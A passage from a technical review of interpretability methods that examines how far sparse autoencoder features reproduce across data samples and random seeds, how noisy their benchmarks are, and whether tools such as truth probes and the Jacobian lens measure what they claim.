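As the model processed a stream of text, its activations filled a series of buffers. Each run trained on a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of every buffer, for a total of 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens.

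The main measure of reconstruction, loss recovered, is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well from the reconstructed activations as from the originals, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. For one BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million training tokens, 0.985 at 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 at 500 million.

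Other functional measures followed no common pattern. A single feature's ability to detect a known concept changed little with the budget. Scores for removing unwanted knowledge from the model rose and fell. In the ReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, more data worsened *feature absorption*, in which other features take over part of the concept that one feature should represent. A dictionary can therefore have converged for one use but not for another.

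Ghosh and colleagues report feature matching for two of the four designs. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the 500-million-token reference at a cosine threshold of 0.7. The last column gives the percentage of features paired with the same counterpart in both the encoder and decoder matchings, regardless of cosine similarity.

| Model | Design | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M | Same counterpart, 5M to 50M |
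|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 | 76 to 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 67 to 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 70 to 82 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 | 66 to 85 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 | 74 to 80 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 47 to 69 |

The shares were still rising at 50 million tokens in all six settings, long after reconstruction had nearly levelled off. Agreement on which features are counterparts is a much weaker result than a shared feature, because matched features can respond to different text. In one matched pair of ReLU features with cosines of around 0.5, the feature from the 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical words, while its counterpart in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with cosines above 0.8,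 both features responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

The threshold strongly affects these percentages. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 73% of features were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. The decline is steady, with no sign of two separate groups of features. Increasing the data from 5 to 50 million tokens roughly doubled the share at 0.3 but raised it sixteenfold at 0.7.

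### What the theorem requires

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features. Their proof also shows why a good loss is easier to reach than stable features.

Let a be the largest gap, over all dictionaries, between the loss on the sample and the loss on unlimited data. Let η be the amount by which the trained dictionary's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest achievable there. The trained dictionary's loss on unlimited data is then at most 2a + η above the minimum, because the two kinds of loss differ by at most a for both the trained dictionary and the one that attains the minimum. Suppose that any dictionary whose features are at least a distance ε from the target has a loss on unlimited data at least Δ above the minimum. If 2a + η is smaller than Δ, the trained features are within ε of the target. If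 this holds for both runs, their features are within 2ε of each other.

More data directly meets only one of the proof's four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Can more data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective | Both runs minimise the same loss over the same kind of data | No, this is up to the researcher |
| Statistical consistency | a shrinks to zero | Yes |
| Optimisation consistency | η shrinks to zero | Not alone, since training can stop early or settle in a poor local minimum |
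| Identifiability | Δ is above zero for every ε | No, this depends on the objective and the data source |

If Δ is tiny, two dictionaries can have almost the same loss and very different features. For example, if Δ grows with the square of ε, then halving the guaranteed distance from the target requires reducing 2a + η to a quarter of its value. Reconstruction loss can therefore seem to have converged while the features are still far from the target. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to predict how many features should be shared at 50 million tokens.

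Identifiability is hard to check in a real model. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves how many samples are enough to determine a dictionary uniquely, but only when the data are sparse combinations of its features. It does not show whether training would find that dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a toy model in which different runs recover the same subspace but divide it into different features. More data would make the estimate of the subspace more precise but would not determine how to divide it.

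Selecting activations by their values breaks the condition of a common objective, so even an unlimited amount of data selected this way need not lead to the features of the full stream. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a method of this kind, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the selected activations had norms 29% larger on average than those in the full stream. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations less well, but in 79% of comparisons, automatically written descriptions of their features were better predictors of when those features would be active.

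### Less data or less training?

The experiment may have varied the amount of training along with the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that every budget had the same number of optimisation steps and that training used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048 activations, these statements can't both be true, because five million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The smallest runs must have had about a hundredth as many steps as the reference, reused activations, or used much smaller batches. If they had fewer steps, the rise from 2% to 29% reflects both sampling error and unfinished optimisation.

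Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how reconstruction depends on the number of distinct activations in the training data. They fixed the total number of activations presented during training and replayed the smaller sets up to 128 times. On Llama-3.1 8B, with 1.28 billion presentations, a dictionary of about 16,000 features needed 20 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of the best share of variance explained. A dictionary eight times as wide needed 160 million. Beyond those points, replaying old activations worked nearly as well as collecting new ones.

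A dictionary can't learn a concept from replayed activations if the sample doesn't contain it. If a concept appears in one of every 5 million activations and the activations are independent, 37% of samples of 5 million will lack the concept, but almost no samples of 50 million will. Koriagin and colleagues did not match features between runs, so their thresholds apply to reconstruction and may be too low for stable features.

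Features can also keep changing long after reconstruction has settled, even when training only repeats the same data. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes over the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Part of the increase that Ghosh and colleagues attribute to data could therefore come from longer training.

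### Signs of a shared start

The smaller budgets and the reference come from the same stream of text, so the smaller samples are probably nested within the reference sample, which inflates agreement. For averages, a nested cosine of 0.70 at a tenth of the data corresponds to about 0.62 between independent samples. If dictionary features behave similarly, nesting pushes some borderline features over the threshold. Nesting can't explain most of the shared features, because pure noise would give a nested cosine of only 0.32.

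A shared initialisation could matter much more. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features from ReLU dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. In two of them, the feature has the same index in both runs (2782 and 1507). With 16,384 features and unrelated random starts, the chance that at least two of three pairs would share an index is about one in 90 million, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same random values. Ghosh and colleagues do not state their seeds, but they kept the other training settings fixed within each comparison, which may have included the seed.

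Other dictionaries with a common origin show the same pattern. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares two training runs that differ in seed and data order but apparently start from the same base dictionary. For more than 99.5% of features, the best match in the other run was the feature with the same index.

A shared start can raise agreement in several ways. If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, two runs from the same start are more likely to reach the same one. Features that are rarely active may hardly move from their initial directions, so they can match closely without having learned anything. The matching can also pick up traces of the start. For example, the algorithm paired the two features numbered 2782, although their average cosine was below 0.2 and they responded to different things. Such traces may partly explain why the encoder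 and decoder matchings agreed on a counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK features after only 5 million tokens.

The rise in agreement with budget doesn't rule out this explanation. If the smaller runs were also shorter, they may have followed nearly the same path as the reference and stopped earlier. Agreement would then rise with budget even if a run from a different starting point ended with different features.

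*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds. Two features counted as matching if each was the other's closest match and their cosine was at least 0.7. When one dictionary was trained on the model and the other on a lightly pruned version, with some weights removed, 50% to 80% of features matched. Those two dictionaries apparently used the same seed, so changing the seed reduced agreement far more than pruning the model did.

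Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, that all of the autoencoders started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed partly explains why another team found matching features in neighbouring layers.

### An experiment with disjoint halves

Training on separate data from separate starts would show how much of the agreement depends on each:

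1. Divide the documents at random into halves A and B of 250 million tokens each.
2. Train one dictionary on each half from seed 1 and another from seed 2. Call them A1, A2, B1 and B2, and give all four the same settings and number of steps.
3. Match their features and compute the share at several thresholds, leaving out features that are never active.
4. Repeat with smaller disjoint samples, replaying activations so that the number of steps stays the same.

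| Comparison | Data | Start | Main sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1 | different | same | sampling error |
| A1 with A2 | same | different | seed variance |
| A1 with B2 | different | different | both |

The comparison of A1 with B2 estimates how many of the same features another team would find with new text and a new seed. If A1 agrees with B1 much more than with B2, sharing a seed raises agreement. If A1 agrees with B2 about as well as with A2, a different sample of that size adds little disagreement beyond what the seed causes. If the agreement between A1 and B2 rises with the sample size while the number of training steps stays fixed, the increase comes from the extra data.

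The Spearman–Brown formula can't convert these results to full-sample reliability, because a dictionary isn't an average and the share of features above a threshold isn't a correlation. But text is plentiful, so researchers could measure full-sample reliability directly with two separate samples of 500 million tokens. This would also provide a reference point for the 29% for Gemma-2-2B. Runs from different seeds often share fewer than half their features even on identical data, as Barez and colleagues note, so the realistic maximum may be far below 100%.

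A functional comparison should accompany the cosines. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass an output test. For dictionaries trained on the two halves, this test could check whether removing a feature changes the model's output in the same way as removing its counterpart.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison of disjoint samples. The closest control is in Li (2026), *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which trains dictionaries for Pythia-70M on 200 million activations. Six runs started from different seeds, and two others shared a start but saw the data in different orders. Li expressed each feature direction in one run as a mixture of directions from another, then used these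 mixtures to transfer a map of how features in one layer affect features in the next. Between seeds, only 20% of decoder directions could be fitted with a single direction from the other run. When Li kept only the features that were active in the other run, the score for reproducing the map, which is 1 for a perfect copy, fell by 0.38 between seeds and by 0.34 for the pair with a shared start, so sharing a start did little to reduce the loss. None of these comparisons used separate samples, so they can't measure sampling error.

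## Variation between random seeds

A dictionary trained on unlimited text could still depend on its random initialisation. The loss of a sparse autoencoder can have many minima, unlike that of a penalised probe, and different seeds may lead to different minima.

### Why more data may not help

Different seeds can produce different dictionaries, either because several dictionaries have the same lowest loss or because training settles in a local minimum. More data fixes neither problem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found between seeds to local minima.

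The earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees can be such a tie. If the activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane, the original and rotated axes are equally sparse on average as well as equally good at reconstruction. Each matched pair of axes has a cosine of only 0.71. But either set of axes spans the whole plane, so both projection matrices are the identity I, and the subspace overlap is

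trace(I × I) / 2 = 1

The two runs recover the same plane but different axes within it. A cosine of 0.71 would just pass the usual threshold of 0.7. In three dimensions, a rotation can leave every new axis with a cosine of at most 0.67 with every old one. In 64 dimensions this maximum can be as low as 0.125, so by that threshold the runs would share no features even though their subspaces were identical.

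*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from order and sign. Runs with the same dictionary can still differ in their feature activations, because a dictionary may describe one activation vector in several ways. With the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (2, 1) is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, or 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

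TopK dictionaries keep a fixed number of features active per token. When they were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, matched decoder directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 features active on a typical token were the same in both runs. Differences between the dictionaries explain some of this disagreement, and ambiguous descriptions may explain the rest.

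### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random seeds, and the two shared only 30% of their features. This is the lowest overlap they highlight, and Llama 3 8B is the largest model they tested. On Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 features shared 42%, although both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Overlap fell with more features in the dictionary or more active features per token, and rose with longer training.

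With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as seeds were added, but seemed to level off above zero. If so, each new run would keep producing some features that no earlier run had found.

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports the same result for dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

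| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable designs reconstruct activations less well. However, in *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) ranked the designs differently on Pythia-160M, with TopK ahead of ReLU. They measured agreement by the mean cosine of matched decoder directions, which was 0.80 for TopK, and chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered the mean. The ranking therefore depends on the training settings and the measure of agreement.

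### Stable and unstable features

Comparing two seeds can't show whether some features are more likely to reappear than others. To estimate each feature's chance of reappearing, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. For each feature in one run, it counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, which is also the share of features that an average pair of runs would have in common. But the rate varied between features, of which 52% were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between.

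Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions than removing unstable ones, which barely changed either. In separate tests, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features were active less than half as often. The comparison allows for how often features are active but not for how strongly, and stable features also had more of the very large activations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

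Unstable features from different seeds may be different axes for the same subspace, as in the 45-degree example. Their decoder directions effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The leading directions from one seed also accounted for another seed's unstable features almost as well as that seed's own leading directions did. This is strong evidence of a shared subspace only where a few directions are enough to account for the features, because two random subspaces that each fill 60% of the dimensions would already overlap by 0.6.

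A synthetic experiment used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to one plane, and generated each activation by adding eight features. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

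Many of the learned features probably pointed partly or wholly out of the plane, because rotation within the plane can't fully explain that 25%. A random direction in the plane has a one-in-four chance of a cosine of at least 0.7 with any given feature, so 20 random directions would almost always include a match.

Longer training reduced instability on GPT-2 but did not eliminate it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

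Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify stable features from a single run. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M from three seeds. After a billion tokens, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs when 64 features were active per token, but only 3% did when 256 were active, partly because most features were almost never active.

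A classifier using six statistics from one run separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They also compared activations, because a feature in a crowded region might have more chances to match something nearby. Across tokens, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of second-best matches had almost no correlation.

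### Training dictionaries to agree

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on squared weights when training TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M. Among features that survived training, the share that matched across seeds in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the features. In one dictionary, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to only about 600.

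Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by selecting a better dictionary size. An ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 features might do as well, but they did not train one. Without the penalty, their dictionaries also had an unusually low match between seeds, with fewer than 10% of decoder directions matching. Lim and colleagues reached 64% at the same layer of the same model, with half as many features.

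The penalty also appeared to improve steering. A language model judged that adding a feature's direction changed the output as expected in 13.0% of trials with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. These figures cover only features with a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%.

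Nelson and colleagues raised agreement between runs by allowing features to have negative activations. On Pythia-160M, the mean cosine between matched directions rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and the number of active features shared by two runs on a typical token rose from about 23 to 31 of 40. Reconstruction became slightly worse, and probes that detected known concepts from a few features were no more accurate.

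Another approach is to combine runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Further training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

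### Whether agreement means better features

Agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. For example, a dictionary of fixed random directions would agree perfectly across seeds while ignoring the data. A penalty or constraint raises agreement by ruling out some solutions. Checking whether it ruled out the right ones requires a separate test, such as steering or detecting known concepts, and the gains on such tests have so far been small or uncertain.

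Agreement between seeds is more informative when training does not enforce it. In the GPT-2 study, the share of stable features fell sharply when dictionaries were trained on a copy of the model with random weights, although automatic explanations could still score highly. Stability therefore detected a difference between the trained and random models that the explanation scores could have missed.

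Runs with different seeds can agree poorly even when their features are close to the true ones. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true features. The matched features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with those of another run. The spare capacity let different runs represent the same true features in different ways.

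Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure feature consistency routinely and treat it as a main goal. If features change with every run, researchers have to name them again each time and can't easily replicate one another's findings. On Pythia-160M, the most frequently active features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 across seeds, while the rarest had a mean of only 0.51. A language model rated the similarity of explanations at 8.3 out of 10 for feature pairs with high cosine similarity, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

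According to one theorem, two dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct a suitable sample of k × C(d, k)² examples exactly with k features per example. Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For 16,384 features with 40 active, the sample would need about 10²⁴³ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem shows only that a unique dictionary is possible under ideal conditions.

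Paulo and Belrose take the opposing view that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. In one run they found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to word fragments. The first feature may be useful even if it doesn't appear in most runs.

Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. How much stability matters depends on the claim. Researchers can use a single dictionary to test whether removing a feature changes a model's answer. But if that dictionary has no feature for a concept, they can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, since a dictionary trained with another seed might have one.

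### Crossing data with seeds

Training on two data halves with two seeds gives four dictionaries, A1, A2, B1 and B2, which can be used to separate the sources of disagreement. Each matched feature can be treated as a unit vector that is the sum of four parts. One is common to all runs, one depends only on the data, one depends only on the seed, and the last, the *interaction*, is specific to a combination of data and seed. If the parts are uncorrelated, their mean squared lengths, T, D, S and I respectively, add up to 1, and the expected cosine between two runs is the sum of the mean squared lengths of the parts they share.

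| Comparison | What the runs share | Expected cosine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with B2 | neither data nor seed | T | 0.70 |
| A1 with A2 | data | T + D | 0.75 |
| A1 with B1 | seed | T + S | 0.85 |

In this example, subtraction gives D = 0.05 and S = 0.15, which leaves I = 0.10. No single comparison isolates one source. Agreement between A1 and A2, for instance, falls short of perfect by S + I.

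The interaction matters most when training has many local minima. If any change to the data or seed leads to a new solution, D and S are near zero, I is large, and the three cosines are about equal. Disagreement between A1 and B1 would then look like sampling error, but larger halves might not reduce it.

The order of the training data is another source of variation. Lim and colleagues trained every seed on the same data in the same order, and note that this probably made their features easier to match. Training on two different halves means using different text at each step, so both D and I include any effect of order. Retraining A1 on the same half in a new order would measure that effect.

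Lee Cronbach, who named coefficient alpha, and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for problems of this kind in the 1960s and early 1970s. Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory divides error among *facets*, the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the test items, the examiner or the day. For a sparse dictionary, the facets are the data sample and the seed. Researchers first estimate the size of each component and then use the estimates to plan a better measurement. The reliability of an average over n_d data samples and n_s seeds is

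T / (T + D/n_d + S/n_s + I/(n_d n_s))

With the example values, one run has a reliability of 0.70. Averaging five seeds on one data sample raises it to 0.88, whereas averaging five samples with one seed raises it only to 0.80. This calculation suits scores, or features with a true counterpart in every run. Averaging axes that each run has rotated differently would not give a meaningful axis. Matching also selects the highest available cosines, so it tends to make T too large.

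### Noise in the scores

Evaluations also involve random choices, so the same dictionary can get different scores on different runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured this noise in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, by scoring one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B five times with different evaluation seeds. The table shows how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to evaluation noise alone.

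| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting known concepts with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activations from automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing an unwanted association by switching off ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one classifier but not others by switching off 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last test, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

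Dictionaries retrained with different seeds can differ in true quality, and evaluation noise adds further variation to their scores. If these two sources are independent, the variance of scores across seeds is the sum of the variance in true quality and the variance from evaluation. Repeating the evaluation reduces only the evaluation variance, so a very precise score for one dictionary is weak evidence about the training method that produced it.

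Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary from three seeds each and scored them at ten points during training. The differences between versions stood out clearly from the variation between seeds and checkpoints on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different version scored best for each seed, so a researcher who trained each version once could have picked any of three as the best.

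Automatic explanations are especially unreliable for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation. This is nearly a generalizability study, but they did not cross all the facets. For each facet they computed the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance due to lasting differences between features, which is reliability in the classical sense.

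One common score measures whether a language model can use an explanation to recognise activating texts. On Pythia-160M, its reliability was 0.82 across paraphrases but only 0.18 across random draws. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability across draws to 0.75 would require averaging over about 14 draws. For a score based on predicting the activation at each token, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the dictionary's design for less than 7%.

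Averages over many features were much steadier. The mean recognition score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, even though the highest-scoring features changed. Paulo and Belrose's finding that features shared by more seeds have better explanations is therefore more reliable than their individual examples. They chose the Supreme Court feature partly because its explanation scored 0.87 while its match in the other run scored 0.56, and choosing a pair for its contrast tends to exaggerate the difference.

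## Reliable but not valid

Comparing fits from two halves of a dataset, or from two random seeds, can show whether a fit would come out the same again, but it cannot establish the fit's *validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is named for.

### Construct validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the four types of validity the committee distinguished. To establish predictive or concurrent validity, psychologists compare test scores with an independent criterion. Scores on an aptitude test, for example, should correlate with later job performance. Content validity requires the test items to be a fair sample of the subject. Construct validity is for tests of qualities such as anxiety,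 which nobody can observe directly and for which no single criterion is adequate.

Evidence for construct validity comes from a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how the quality relates to other things. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) summarises the two main kinds of prediction, which are that the measure should correlate with related concepts (*convergent validity*) and stay distinct from nuisances (*discriminant validity*). In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists test such networks and argues that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

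Interpretability labels are also claims about constructs. *Case Study*, an online assessment of sparse autoencoder features, considers a feature labelled "deception". The usual evidence for the label is the texts that activate the feature most, but this is circular because the label came from those texts. A discriminant test would check whether the feature stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction, but according to the assessment, researchers rarely run one.

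### Why both halves share a systematic error

Measurement errors can be random or systematic, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes in its introduction to measurement theory. Classical test theory counts anything that repeats as part of the true score, including a systematic error. To separate the two, write a test score as

x = c + b + e

where c is the quality of interest, b is something else that the test consistently responds to, and e is random error. If the three are uncorrelated and have variances C, B and E, then

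R = (C + B) / (C + B + E)

correlation of x with c = √(C / (C + B + E)) = √R × √(C / (C + B))

The factor √R is the reliability ceiling. The other factor depends on how much of the stable variance belongs to the intended quality, and comparing halves gives no information about it. Suppose an anxiety test has C = 20, B = 70 and E = 10, where b is a tendency to agree with any statement. Its reliability is 0.90, but its correlation with anxiety is only 0.45. Doubling the test's length would raise its reliability to 0.95 but its correlation with anxiety only to 0.46.

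The same applies to directions. If u is the direction a tool should capture and t is the target it converges to, the cosine between a fit and u is about √R × cos(t, u). When t is 60 degrees from u, even unlimited data gives a cosine of only 0.50.

### A truth probe that measures length

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth and collects 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements. The true statements average 16 words and the false ones 8, perhaps because writers added details to make the true ones accurate. Within each class, lengths have a standard deviation of 2 words.

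Let the activations vary along 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. One coordinate is higher by 1 for true statements. Another rises by 1 for every two words, so it is higher by 4 for the true statements in this collection. The other 98 are unrelated to either. The difference of class means then has the target

t = (1, 4, 0, …, 0)

which has a length of √17, or 4.12. Its cosine with the truth direction is 1/4.12, or 0.24, and its cosine with the length direction is 0.97. A logistic probe would converge to the same direction, because the noise is equal in every coordinate.

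The formula for a difference of two means gives the split-half agreement:

r = 1 / (1 + 4 × 100 / (2,000 × 17)) = 0.988

The halves agree almost perfectly because true statements are longer than false ones in both. If the activations contained no information about truth, the target would be (0, 4, 0, …, 0) and r would still be 0.988.

Testing on held-out statements from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem either. The table gives the expected AUROC on four test sets, ignoring the small remaining sampling error.

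| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| True (long) against false (short), as in training | 0.998 |
| True against false, equal lengths | 0.57 |
| True (short) against false (long) | 0.005 |
| Long false against short false | 0.997 |

A probe along the truth direction alone would score 0.76 on each of the first three tests and 0.50 on the last. The valid probe therefore looks worse than the invalid one on the training distribution.

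### Disputes over the Jacobian lens

In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens converged at the expected rate but was worse at predicting the model's next token than the logit lens, which requires no fitting. The Jacobian lens's strongest channels amplified activations about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream, which gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. More prompts would not help, since the imbalance is part of the average Jacobian, J. Replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix, improved the predictions at every layer. At layer 12 the score reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

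This remedy is a form of shrinkage. Since (J + λI)h = Jh + λh, the new lens is a mixture of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens, and it approaches the logit lens as λ grows. At layer 12 it scores higher than the logit lens alone, which is evidence that J contributes something, but this is only one layer of one small model. Better scores at other layers may only reflect the shift toward the logit lens.

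Another attempt to reproduce the lens's advantage, on GPT-2 small and medium, failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The first fit used only 30 sequences, so sampling error could have explained the failure, but fitting on 150 gave nearly the same result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence had a much larger effect. In the early layers of the small model, it improved the correct token's typical rank from about 8,300 to about 400, so the main error there was systematic. The logit lens still did better, usually placing the token in the top 43.

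One variant in that attempt, which kept only the largest 1% of the lens's entries, appeared to succeed, coming out ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of the same nine tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens rank well on average whatever the activation contains, so the criterion also had a validity problem.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers the more general reply that next-token prediction is the wrong criterion. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But when Gurnee and colleagues used the lenses to look for unstated intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens came first and the tuned lens last on all six sets of prompts. On two of the sets, the next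 token was just a period or a line break, and the tuned lens found almost none of these concepts.

The Jacobian lens also did better in intervention tests. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Swapping one concept for another with the Jacobian lens also changed the answer more often than with the other lenses, in models of three sizes.

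*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, suggests why the two criteria conflict. A tuned lens's predictions include conclusions that later layers have yet to reach, whereas a Jacobian lens is based on changes too small to trigger that later processing. The reviewer reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

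*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also gives evidence against judging a lens by how well it matches the final output. On Qwen3.6-27B, a lens spanning 39 layers matched the model's top token only 2% of the time, yet it preserved the unstated concept *Italy* in a riddle about a boot-shaped country. In Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times, a lens from one loop to the next had better overall statistics but lost the concept.

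In the Ouro results, a well-sampled lens was also misleading. A lens fitted to 1,000 prompts and aimed at the final output showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the same prompts but aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The first lens missed this content because the average effect on the final output had faded at the loop boundaries. A researcher who relied on that lens would have concluded that the earlier loops had no meaningful content.

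An average can also be unlike any of the items averaged. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies different directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* reports that in four open models, the average Jacobian's singular values were visibly different from those of single-context Jacobians.

None of this shows that the Jacobian lens works on GPT-2. Neither test on that model looked for intermediate concepts, so the reply leaves open whether the lens would find them. The failed replication did test predictions of tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose, and the logit lens did better there too. Evidence from another model is limited. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in the later middle layers of Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens found 25 suppressed tokens and the logit lens found 21. All four disagreements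 favoured the Jacobian lens, but if each were equally likely to favour either lens, all four would favour the same one one time in eight.

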